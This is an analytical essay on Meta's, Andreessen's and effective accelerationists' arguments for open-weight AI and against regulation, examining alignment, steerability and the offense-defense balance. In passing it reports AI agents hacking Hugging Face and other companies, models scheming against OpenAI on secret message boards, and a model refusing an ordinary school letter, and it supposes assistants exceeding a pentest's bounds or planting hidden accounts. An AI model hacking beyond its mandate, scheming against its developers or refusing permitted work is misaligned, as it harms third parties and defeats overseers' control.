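# Open-Weights and Accelerationist Arguments Against AI Regulation: Do They Assume That Alignment Is Cheap and Defense Wins?

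## What do these advocates want, and what does a reader need to know to judge their case?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify on their own machine. ChatGPT and Claude, by contrast, stay on their makers' servers, where users send them requests and get replies. Since 2022, some investors, technology executives and online writers have argued that governments should not restrict who builds or publishes capable AI. Critics reply that criminals can use a published model as easily as scientists can, and that nobody can take it back. The two sides disagree about whether the world is safer or more dangerous when anyone can download a capable model and direct it at any goal.

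By the autumn of 2026, companies were arguing about this publicly. In late September Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a report on GLM-5.3, a model released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic argued that the model poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and change it. An MIT Technology Review article, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes, contrasted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Both men have a financial interest in the debate, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs a model.

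### What a developer publishes, and what it gives up

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine what output the model produces for a given input. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on a very large number of examples, and the finished weights contain whatever the model has learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing. A user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, with far less money and skill than it took to make.

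Developers can offer different levels of access to their models. Some models are never released. Others are available through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. In all these arrangements, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and publishing the weights ends that control.

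People often describe such a release as "open source", as Meta does with its own models, but most releases provide less than the term implies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system, along with the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition, as the OSPO Alliance (2025) noted, and neither do many other commercial releases.

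The distinction matters for the advocates' frequent argument that open software is safer because many people can look for its flaws. Nobody can read a file of weights line by line, as a programmer reads source code. Outsiders can run an open-weight model, probe it and study its internals, which is more than a closed model allows, but the data and history behind it may stay hidden. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes one expert who advises caution with such models for this reason.

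A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see what users ask, cut anyone off, or recall the model. The fullest official account of these losses is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote at President Biden's request. A company that serves a model from its own machines keeps these controls. Anthropic, for example, screens queries for signs of hacking or weapons work and can close accounts. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a published model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier for casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find another copy. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party could control it.

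Open-weight models are also harder to fix. If someone discovers a flaw in a closed model, the provider can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, and people who find the flaw useful have no reason to switch.

Safeguards against harmful use include refusals, filters and monitoring. Filters and monitoring are usually separate programs on the provider's servers, so they aren't included when the weights are released. Refusals are trained into the weights, but anyone who downloads the model can train them away, and researchers have found this surprisingly easy. Closed models are also vulnerable. Users can get around their refusals with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks, and a thief could in principle steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of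 December 2025. Releasing the weights therefore makes refusals easier to remove, which is a difference of degree, but it makes recalling the model almost impossible.

Governments keep some leverage over open-weight models after publication. The largest models need more hardware than most people own, so their users tend to rent it, and governments can regulate the firms that rent it out. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export law can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

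These apparent drawbacks are what attract many users to open-weight models. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to anyone. Speakers of a small language can adapt a model when no company would do it for them. A provider that can cut off a criminal's access can also cut off anyone else's, but a business that builds on downloaded weights doesn't have to worry that the supplier will raise the price or shut down the service. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

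The stakes of a release depend on how capable the model is, and the best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports a July estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A skill that appears in a closed American model in spring may therefore be free to download by winter from a company outside the reach of American law. Both camps cite this as evidence for their side.

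### One assistant, five ways to describe it

Several terms in this debate are easy to confuse. Suppose a security engineer asks an AI assistant to break into her own company's network, list the weak points and stop there. Companies pay human experts to do this work, which is called penetration testing.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue, but this definition is incomplete until someone specifies whose goals those are. Bengio and colleagues say they could be the goals of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If an engineer asks an assistant to test her network, an assistant aligned with her goals runs the test, keeps to the limits she set and tells her honestly what it found. One aligned with its developer's goals might first require proof that the network is hers.

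A steerable system reliably does whatever its current user or operator wants. In the engineer's case, the two ideas are nearly the same. But if a thief downloads the same assistant and gives it the same instructions for the same network, a steerable assistant will do the job just as well for him, without any malfunction. This is misuse, which means harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about.

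Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it. For example, an engineer tells an AI assistant to stop at the edge of her network, but it continues into a supplier's network. This setting is fairly realistic. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for a more serious case, in which AI systems escape everyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

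An assistant might carry on because it misread the instruction, or because it has goals of its own, meaning stable aims that shape its behavior and that no user or developer chose for it. If it left itself a hidden account on every network it tested, no matter who hired it or what they asked, such a goal would be a reasonable explanation. The phrase "goals of its own" describes a pattern in what a system does, and doesn't imply that the system is conscious, has desires or is alive.

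### What it would mean for defense to win

Suppose the engineer and the thief both have the assistant. The thief needs only one way into the network, while the engineer has to close them all. But she knows the network and can start before he does, and any hole she closes is also closed to every other thief. Advantages like these determine the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to cause a given harm compared with preventing it.

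A situation is defense-dominant if spreading a capability to everyone lowers total harm, because defenders gain more from it than attackers. A little arithmetic shows what this demands. Total harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average damage of a success:

*H* = *N* × *p* × *D*

Suppose thieves make 1,000 attempts a year and 5% succeed, which gives 50 break-ins. A capable model is then released, which makes attacks easier, and attempts triple to 3,000. If defenders use the same model to cut the success rate to 1%, there are 30 break-ins, and the release has reduced the harm. If they cut it only to 3%, there are 90. If the damage per break-in stays the same, the release reduces total damage only when the success rate falls by a larger factor than the number of attempts rises.

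These figures are invented, but they illustrate why anecdotes settle so little here. The claim that defense wins allows for more attacks, so it is not refuted when criminals use an open model in one. Nor is it established when defenders use an open model to fix a thousand bugs. The balance between attack and defense also depends on the situation rather than the model, so the same model might favor defenders in computer security and attackers in biology, where nobody can send out a fix overnight.

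Marginal risk, a measure that comes up constantly in this debate, is the harm that a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. If attackers can get an equally good assistant elsewhere, the marginal risk of publishing another is small. NTIA reasoned this way in July 2024 and concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions on open-weight models, but also did not show that restrictions would never be appropriate. The measure is fair, but Bengio and colleagues point out that each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so a long run of small, acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one.

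### The advocates

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the oldest of the three bodies of advocacy. Its supporters want technology and markets to advance as fast as possible. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a statement of principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from the physics of how life arose.

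Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "Why AI Will Save the World" on June 6, 2023, and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. He invests in the industry and has a large audience there.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the company's case in a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward." A year later he warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. On August 10, 2026, he published a successor to the letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) reported that Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, the same day.

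These advocates all oppose laws that would limit who may build or publish capable AI, or that would make developers slow down. Meta accepts more government involvement than the others, since Zuckerberg supports export controls on chips and would show the government new models while they are still in training.

These advocates have different reasons, so a good reply to one may not answer the others. According to the e/acc manifesto, which Santiago Cortés quotes in *E/acc rising*, the engine of technology and capital "cannot be stopped". Andreessen wants the free market to decide AI's future, and denies that AI can want anything, because it is not alive. Zuckerberg does not deny that AI can want things. He expects safety to come from a balance of power among many people who each have a strong AI working for them.

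Much of this advocacy nevertheless relies on two assumptions. The first is that alignment is cheap, meaning that getting an AI system to pursue the goals it is meant to takes so little extra effort that developers will do it without a law requiring them to. Some advocates believe this because they think AI has no goals of its own, others because they think it is easy to steer. The second is that defense wins, meaning that defenders will gain more from a widely available model than the people who misuse it.

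The two assumptions are linked. If alignment is easy, in the sense that any downloaded assistant does exactly what its user wants, the engineer need not worry that hers will enter a supplier's network on its own. But the thief's assistant is just as dependable, so whether the release did any good depends entirely on the offense-defense balance. If defense would win with dependable tools but the tools are not dependable, the assistant the engineer uses to defend her network may itself break into it.

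## What is Meta's case for open models, and how has it changed since 2024?

Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on July 23, 2024, alongside Llama 3.1, whose largest version Meta billed as the first open model to reach the frontier. Legislators were then considering limits on such releases, and Time named two of the bills, SB 1047 in California and the ENFORCE Act in Congress. Much of the letter is about business. Zuckerberg resented Apple's control over what Meta could build for the iPhone, and did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He added that Meta could afford to give Llama away because its business did not depend on selling access to models. But he also claimed that open models would be safer than closed ones.

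### The safety argument of 2024

Zuckerberg divides harm from AI into intentional harm, or misuse, and unintentional harm. Unintentional harm ranges from bad health advice to a model that copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense, so it includes loss of control.

Zuckerberg argues that open models are less likely to cause unintentional harm because anyone can examine them, and he says open-source software has been more secure for this reason. The comparison only partly applies to AI, because outsiders can test published weights but can't read them like source code.

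His argument about misuse is longer, and goes roughly like this:

1. Models learn from information that is already on the internet, so the right baseline is a search engine. What counts is whether a model helps a wrongdoer more than Google would.
2. Individuals may one day use models to work out entirely new harms, and the baseline will then stop being reassuring.
3. From that point safety depends on a balance of power. Small attackers have little compute, meaning the chips and electricity needed to run AI, while governments and large institutions have a lot. As long as everyone has models of a similar generation, the institutions can keep the small attackers in check.
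4. Hostile states have plenty of compute too, but closing the models would not keep them out. They would steal the weights, and startups, universities and small businesses would be the ones to go without.

Comparing a model with a search engine is a way to measure marginal risk, and it is a fair test for a model that mostly repeats its training data. It is of little use for the models of 2026, which can break into a company's network. Meta's argument therefore depends mostly on its third step.

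That step depends on how much compute each side has, not how many people. If honest users outnumbered criminals a thousand to one but the criminals owned most of the chips, the criminals would win by Zuckerberg's reasoning. If one competent police force owned most of the chips instead, it could hold off many small gangs, even if no other honest person in the country used AI. Zuckerberg's argument doesn't support the claim that good people will be safe because there are more of them, though it is easy to read the letter that way.

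His example is Meta's own social networks, where the company's large AI systems catch wrongdoers who run smaller ones. The comparison overstates the defender's advantage, because Meta can watch every Facebook account and close any of them, but nobody can watch every copy of a model running on strangers' machines. A gang with a few dozen rented chips has far less compute than Meta or the Pentagon, but it may have far more than the county hospital it is attacking, and the larger institutions' advantage may not protect that hospital.

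The third step also doesn't favor open models by itself. The condition about similar generations protects institutions from attackers with better models. Institutions that had the best models to themselves would more than meet that condition, and would be even safer from small attackers. Openness adds help for defenders whom closed companies would not serve, or who could not pay.

Two critics answered the letter in Time. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected authoritarian states to use models like Llama for their own purposes. Chaudhry, who is originally from Pakistan, also said that AI-powered attacks endanger countries with young institutions and little money far more than they endanger Silicon Valley. Both points challenge the compute premise. If the side with more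 compute prevails, a dictatorship will defeat its dissidents and a rich gang will defeat a poor country's government.

Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, argued that attackers need to get lucky only once, while defenders need to get lucky every time. He said a virus can kill in days, while a treatment can take years to deploy. More compute helps defenders only when they are short of it, and in medicine the delay often comes from trials and manufacturing.

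Miotti also mocked the fourth step, saying that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI and proposes to give it to them for free. This overlooks a difference between theft and publication. A stolen model goes to one intelligence service, which may well guard it, while a published model is also available to every small criminal. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to doubt that closed weights will keep a model from China, but it doesn't justify letting a ransomware gang have it. Theft was also less certain than Zuckerberg made it sound, since Bengio and colleagues still knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights at the end of 2025.

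Zuckerberg wrote that Meta aimed to mitigate risks before release. The newsletter Transformer complained that he did not acknowledge how trivially others could undo the mitigations. This matters less to his argument than it might seem to, because in the third step he assumes that bad actors will have working models and expects larger institutions to stop them anyway.

### Meta closes its best model

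Zuckerberg's support for open models was already conditional in 2024, when he said on a podcast that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). In Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, 2025, he wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every domain, to raise "novel safety concerns", and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He didn't say what the concerns were or how capable a model would have to be before Meta held it back.

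The 2025 letter also introduced the idea of a "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which each person directs toward their own goals, and Meta has built its case on that idea since. Zuckerberg presented it as the alternative to AI that replaces jobs. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in comments reported by Futurism that "everyone" includes business owners, who will choose to automate other people's work if they can. An AI that reliably serves whoever directs it may therefore replace jobs too.

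Meta had been publishing the weights of its Llama models since February 2023. On April 8, 2026, it introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not release the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include new open models.

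Meta also began to charge for access, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that Muse Spark 1.1 cost less than most comparable models. Advertising can still subsidize Meta's AI, so the company depends less on such sales than Anthropic or OpenAI does. But in 2024 Zuckerberg suggested that closed companies warned about open models partly because they sold access to their own. By that reasoning, Meta's new caution may also be partly motivated by sales.

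### The 2026 essay

On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg published "The Future is for Everyone" and Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. Glimmer is a small model, with 30 billion parameters according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and it comes under Apache 2.0, a standard license with few restrictions. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta also planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

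The essay has a wider scope than the 2024 letter. Zuckerberg argues that people disagree about values and want incompatible things, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them, however well its makers aligned it. Societies have handled such disagreement by letting people and institutions with competing interests check each other. He therefore proposes to base AI safety on this balance of power, and to achieve it by giving everyone their own superintelligence.

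Meta's essay supports this with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today because richer people could no longer buy better arguments. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent cybersecurity expert could break into almost anything, but Zuckerberg expects every system to become more secure if everyone has one.

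The lawyer is the better example because a court has a judge and rules, so when both parties argue equally well, the merits have a better chance of deciding the case. A computer network has no judge, so if the thief and the engineer have equally good experts, the outcome depends on the offense-defense balance, and their equality doesn't determine which side that balance favors. To fill this gap, Zuckerberg predicts that widely deployed AI will harden and update every system until most of the world's code is verifiably secure. He expects this "over time" and says that critical systems need faster hardening in the meantime.

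When he turns to misuse, he writes that police and armies have always had more weapons and better intelligence than criminals, and that with AI they will have more compute and "in some cases" more advanced models too. He says defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". He keeps the 2024 premise about compute but drops the condition that everyone should have similar models. He also presents the defenders' advantage as something society has to ensure, and he offers little reason to think that spreading models ensures it.

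Most of these defenders work for governments, yet Zuckerberg also warns against government tyranny and wants the balance of power to favor individuals. Strong government defenders are compatible with that goal. In a working democracy, the police can overpower any one gang but could not hold down the whole population. To preserve that arrangement, the state's AI must be stronger than any attacker's but weaker than the public's combined. Whether it stays within those limits depends on who buys the chips, not on whether weights are published.

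He proposes that AI companies give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with engineers who can use them to find and patch weak points in critical systems. This would give the government a head start on the public without formally delaying release. He objects to mandatory waiting periods because even a month's delay could end the United States' lead, though he grants that when the lead is longer, taking more time may be safer. To prevent biological weapons, he would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, but he would change course if examples of harm began to appear. Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them.

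### Does mass adoption prove alignment?

Zuckerberg also changes what alignment is for. He complains that most companies use it to enforce their own values, and cites a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. Meta wants agents that share the goals of the person using them, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Apart from those boundaries, this is steerability, so a burglar's agent would share the burglar's goals. The victims would have to rely on other people's agents or on the boundaries, which the burglar can remove from a downloaded model.

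He then argues that widespread use will show when alignment is solved. People won't hand sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust, and they won't trust agents that work against them. So if billions of people come to use such agents and scrutinize them, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". The argument holds if nobody adopts an unaligned agent. But people decide whether to trust an agent by how it behaves in ordinary use, so they could adopt an unaligned agent that behaves well in those conditions.

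If an agent worked against its user once in every ten million tasks, and a billion people each gave it 20 tasks a day, it would betray about 2,000 users daily. But the average user would experience this only about once in 1,400 years, and so would have good reason to keep trusting the agent.

Zuckerberg could fairly reply that he wrote "scrutinizing" as well as "using". Two thousand betrayals a day would cause an outcry, and a billion users will find rare faults that no laboratory test would. But this scrutiny depends on victims noticing the harm, so it works much less well for an agent that leaves a hidden account on every network it tests, or one that behaves until a stranger plants hostile instructions in an email it reads. It also doesn't help when the harm falls on someone other than the user, because the user is still satisfied. Popularity is some evidence that an agent does what people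 ask in normal conditions, but most of the dangerous cases arise in abnormal ones.

### One system against everyone else

The essay also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better and uses the gains to improve itself further. Zuckerberg thinks any lab that refuses to devote substantial compute to this will fall behind. But he grants that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of the same hardware. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute, and become the singular superintelligence he fears.

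His figure makes it possible to work out how small that fraction is. Let *s* be the system's share of the world's compute, and let *k* be how many times more it gets from each chip than everyone else does. The system outweighs the rest when *k* × *s* is greater than 1 − *s*, which means when

*s* > 1 / (*k* + 1)

If *k* is 100, the threshold is 1/101, just under 1%. A single large company could own that much.

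Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough compute to devote some to self-improvement and still leave the "significant majority" to people's own goals. But even with 99% of the world's chips, people would fall slightly short of one system that used the other 1% a hundred times as efficiently. A majority of chips is enough only if *k*, the system's efficiency advantage, stays small, which requires efficiency gains to spread quickly from whoever finds them. There is some reason to hope they will, because he notes that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, and several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time. But he also calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and nobody knows how far a self-improving system could get in two months.

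The market test for alignment also doesn't apply to a self-improving system inside a lab, because the system has no customers whose trust it must win. Zuckerberg writes that such a system is by definition advancing its own goals, which he considers acceptable while the balance of power holds. If a system showed signs of harmful behavior, he would want the labs to "coordinate and adjust". But he has just argued that a lab that holds back inevitably loses ground, and he doesn't explain what would keep the labs to such an agreement. The closest he comes is to suggest that an industry-wide version of Meta's board review would be useful.

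### The critics and Meta's best answer

Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, collected replies to the essay for the Associated Press. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else could control something far smarter, and called on governments to pause advanced AI development. The technology newsletter Platformer complained that Zuckerberg had redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, when it should be about whether people can control the systems they build. It pointed to recent revelations that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards.

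These incidents count against the idea that alignment is nearly solved. It is less clear that they count against openness, because OpenAI, a closed lab, held the weights on its own servers and still failed to keep its models under control.

Meta's case is strongest on the concentration of power. If nobody can yet guarantee that a powerful AI will behave, it is dangerous to have only one, or a few whose makers answer to nobody. Zuckerberg thinks the worst case is a lab that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself, since no other system could then check them. In Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, he said that centralization worries him more than any specific risk others discuss. Aguirre's pause would also need an authority to enforce it on every lab in every country, and Zuckerberg would ask who checks that authority. Matt Lane of the digital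 rights group Fight for the Future, who does not admire Zuckerberg, agreed that people need shared access to open AI to protect things like voting systems from AI-assisted hacking.

This answer justifies having many independent developers more than it justifies publishing weights. Zuckerberg writes that several frontier labs with different values could check each other, but closed labs could do that too. In a reply summarized by Shimabukuro (2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralized AI for decades, objected that a balance of power among a system's users is not a balance of power over the system itself. If everybody's personal superintelligence runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licenses, Meta still has power over all of them. Open weights would answer Goertzel's objection, provided they were the weights of the best models.

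### What Meta released next

In September 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On October 12 it announced its most capable models yet, offering them only through its own API and coding tool (Meta, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). Three days later it made an open release, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

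According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), open weights "carry their own considerations", so the company gave the model extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without outside guardrails. Meta found that the model met its thresholds for release. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with this training added, which would mean that Meta kept its August promise. He ranks it well ahead of other American open models but behind the Chinese GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He also criticizes the license, which is stricter than Glimmer's. It includes an acceptable-use policy and requires companies that deploy the model and take in more than $20 million a month to get a separate agreement with Meta.

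Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, contrasted this with Zuckerberg's warning that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their strongest models secret. The two statements can be reconciled, because Meta sells access to Muse Wonder and so isn't keeping it for itself. But by withholding weights for security, Meta accepts that some models are too capable to publish, at least for a while. It then differs from the regulators it opposes mainly over who should decide which models those are, and Zuckerberg would leave that decision to Meta's board.

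## What do Andreessen and the effective accelerationists claim about AI's goals?

Zuckerberg accepts that an AI system might pursue goals of its own, and he wants other systems to hold it in check. Marc Andreessen thinks AI won't have goals of its own. In "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay his firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published in June 2023, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error". He writes that people build, own and control AI, and that it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will".

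Effective accelerationists oppose much the same regulation, and Andreessen lists two of them, Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord, among the "patron saints" of his later manifesto. But they expect intelligence to outgrow the human body, and Verdon wants to help it do so. Their founding notes contain no promise that AI will remain a tool.

### The toaster argument

Andreessen argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive and didn't evolve. Animals have drives, he says, because billions of years of evolution primed them to fight for survival. He dismisses the fear that AI will develop goals as a "superstitious handwave". In August 2025 he was still arguing that people should think of AI as code, in a podcast conversation with James Ellis, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*.

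Andreessen has a point about drives. People tend to picture a powerful AI as a power-hungry person, but the human hunger for power has an evolutionary history that a computer program lacks. Intelligence alone is no reason to assume that a program fears death.

But something can have a goal without being alive. A chess program works reliably toward checkmate, and an opponent who treats it as trying to win will predict its moves far better than one who doesn't. A programmer chose that goal, but the worry about AI is that training might produce a goal nobody chose. A model can score well in training by pursuing what its developers meant, or by pursuing something else that coincides with it in every training example. The two models would behave differently only in situations the training never covered. Finding out whether this happens in practice takes experiments, because the fact that AI isn't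 alive doesn't settle it.

Calling AI "code" obscures this, because engineers write the program that does the training but not the weights that come out of it.

Andreessen also treats owning an AI as if it meant controlling it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attacked this in a reply a week after the essay appeared: "The claim that you will completely control any system you build is obviously false". He added that a hacker like Andreessen should know this. One of his examples is Chernobyl, where the scientists who built the reactor did not want it to melt down.

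Andreessen could answer that a reactor doesn't want anything either, so Chernobyl is no evidence that machines turn on their makers. That is true, but if a machine without goals can cause a disaster that its owners tried to avoid, then proving that AI has no goals would not prove that AI is safe. His views on nuclear power offer a better answer. He thinks governments regulated it so heavily out of fear that the regulation did more damage than the accidents. On that view, some loss of control comes with any powerful technology and is worth accepting. This is a serious position, but it depends on how bad the worst accident could be, a question that the toaster comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

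The essay's critics included people who favor AI. Point Nine, another venture capital firm, published a rejoinder called *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. Its author agreed with everything Andreessen wrote about the benefits and was investing in the same kinds of startups.

### Can anyone test the fear?

Andreessen also calls predictions of catastrophe unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were nearing a danger zone. He says the answers mostly amount to "You can't prove it won't happen!"

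These were good questions in 2023, when many warnings came with no measurement that could have proved them wrong. Researchers can't test a prediction of human extinction directly, but they can test the steps that would lead to it. For example, they can give a model an instruction that conflicts with another aim and see which it follows. Developers can also announce in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to publish. Meta now does this with its release thresholds, which are at least an attempt to mark the danger zone.

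His own claim that AI has no goals because it isn't alive does worse by this standard. It is unfalsifiable too, because no behavior could count as evidence against it. An AI agent could lie to its operators, copy itself to another company's servers and resist every attempt to shut it down, and it would still not be alive, so by his reasoning it would still have no goals.

A defender of Andreessen can make a more modest argument, that law is backed by force and should respond to demonstrated dangers. Physicists can show that a nuclear chain reaction grows out of control, and doctors can show the same of a virus, but in 2023 nobody could point to a chatbot that had done anything comparable. This argument puts the burden of proof on the regulator, which many people would think right. But it depends on the evidence available at the time, so it gets weaker with each incident like the one in 2026,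 when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

Much of the essay is about motives instead. Andreessen borrows the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economics of regulation, named after two groups that favored banning alcohol in 1920s America. The Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while the bootleggers stood to make money by selling it illegally. He thinks frightened researchers are the Baptists of AI, and that large AI companies are bootleggers who want rules too expensive for small competitors to follow. He also counts people paid to study AI risk among the bootleggers, and compares the movement to an apocalyptic cult. His warning about large companies deserves attention, but by the same test, a venture capitalist with money in AI startups has a financial motive to oppose regulation. Andreessen concedes that impugning people's motives is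 not enough.

### "Alignment with what?"

In the essay, Andreessen uses "alignment" to mean the effort to stop AI from producing hate speech and misinformation. He writes almost nothing about how to make an AI system do what its makers intend. He asks "Alignment with what?" and, if the answer is human values, whose values. He expects any framework for restricting speech to expand without limit, as he believes happened on social media, and tells readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI.

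Andreessen never quite argues that alignment takes little effort. If AI has no goals, the only thing left to align is how it talks to people, and he objects to others choosing that. His question about whose values AI should follow is fair, and researchers' definition of alignment also leaves it open. But if an engineer's AI assistant strays from her network into a supplier's, she has a problem regardless of anyone's politics.

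In the same passage he predicts that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", and that how it operates may matter more than anything ever has. This is hard to reconcile with his toaster comparison. If one kind of software runs everything, small faults in its goals would matter enormously, whether or not it is alive.

### The good guys with good goals

Andreessen lists five common fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four but accepts the fifth, writing that AI will, "no question", make things easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

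Andreessen does not think restricting AI is an option. He argues that AI, unlike scarce plutonium, is mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses, so stopping its spread would take a police state. He offers two remedies instead.

The first is existing law. Hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is legal. If someone finds one, legislators can ban that use without restricting the technology. This works well against people who fear being caught and whom the police can reach, but much less well against a hacker in a country that won't extradite him, or a weapon that kills thousands before anyone is arrested.

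Andreessen recognizes that prevention matters more than prosecution, so his second remedy is defensive AI. He writes that the same abilities that help bad people pursue bad goals are also useful to "good guys with good goals". He wants major efforts to use it for cyberdefense, biological defense and hunting terrorists, and says there is "no question" that a world full of AI will be much safer than today's.

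That sentence depends on both assumptions behind this advocacy. All the goals in it belong to people, so it requires the AI to do what its user wants. It also requires the good guys to gain more from AI than the bad guys do. Andreessen gives a reason to think both sides will gain, but no reason to think the good guys will gain more.

Andreessen uses "good guys" to mean the people whose job is to prevent harm. That is a narrower group than the honest public, and his remedy would work just as well if only they had the best models. His one detailed example is fake video, where he proposes that people use cryptographic signatures to prove that a recording is real. This is a good example of defense winning, because forging a signature is vastly harder than checking one. But that advantage comes from the mathematics of signatures and would exist even if the defenders had no AI, so the example doesn't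 show that defenders will have the advantage when attackers have the same AI.

In March 2024 Andreessen told the economist Tyler Cowen (2024), in *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*, that "it is really hard to do security without open source". He was contrasting open source with an approach to security that hides source code. His argument, like Zuckerberg's version of it, applies only partly to model weights.

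The same month, he compared security at American AI labs to Swiss cheese. Fortune (2024) reported that he assumed Chinese spies had "fully penetrated" the labs, perhaps by bribing cleaners to plug USB sticks into laptops, and that China was downloading their research every night. If he was right, keeping weights secret did little to keep them from China. But some of the best-funded technology companies were then also unable to protect their most valuable files, which makes his confidence in defenders harder to understand. He might reply that the labs had hardly tried, but the same is true of many hospitals and water companies.

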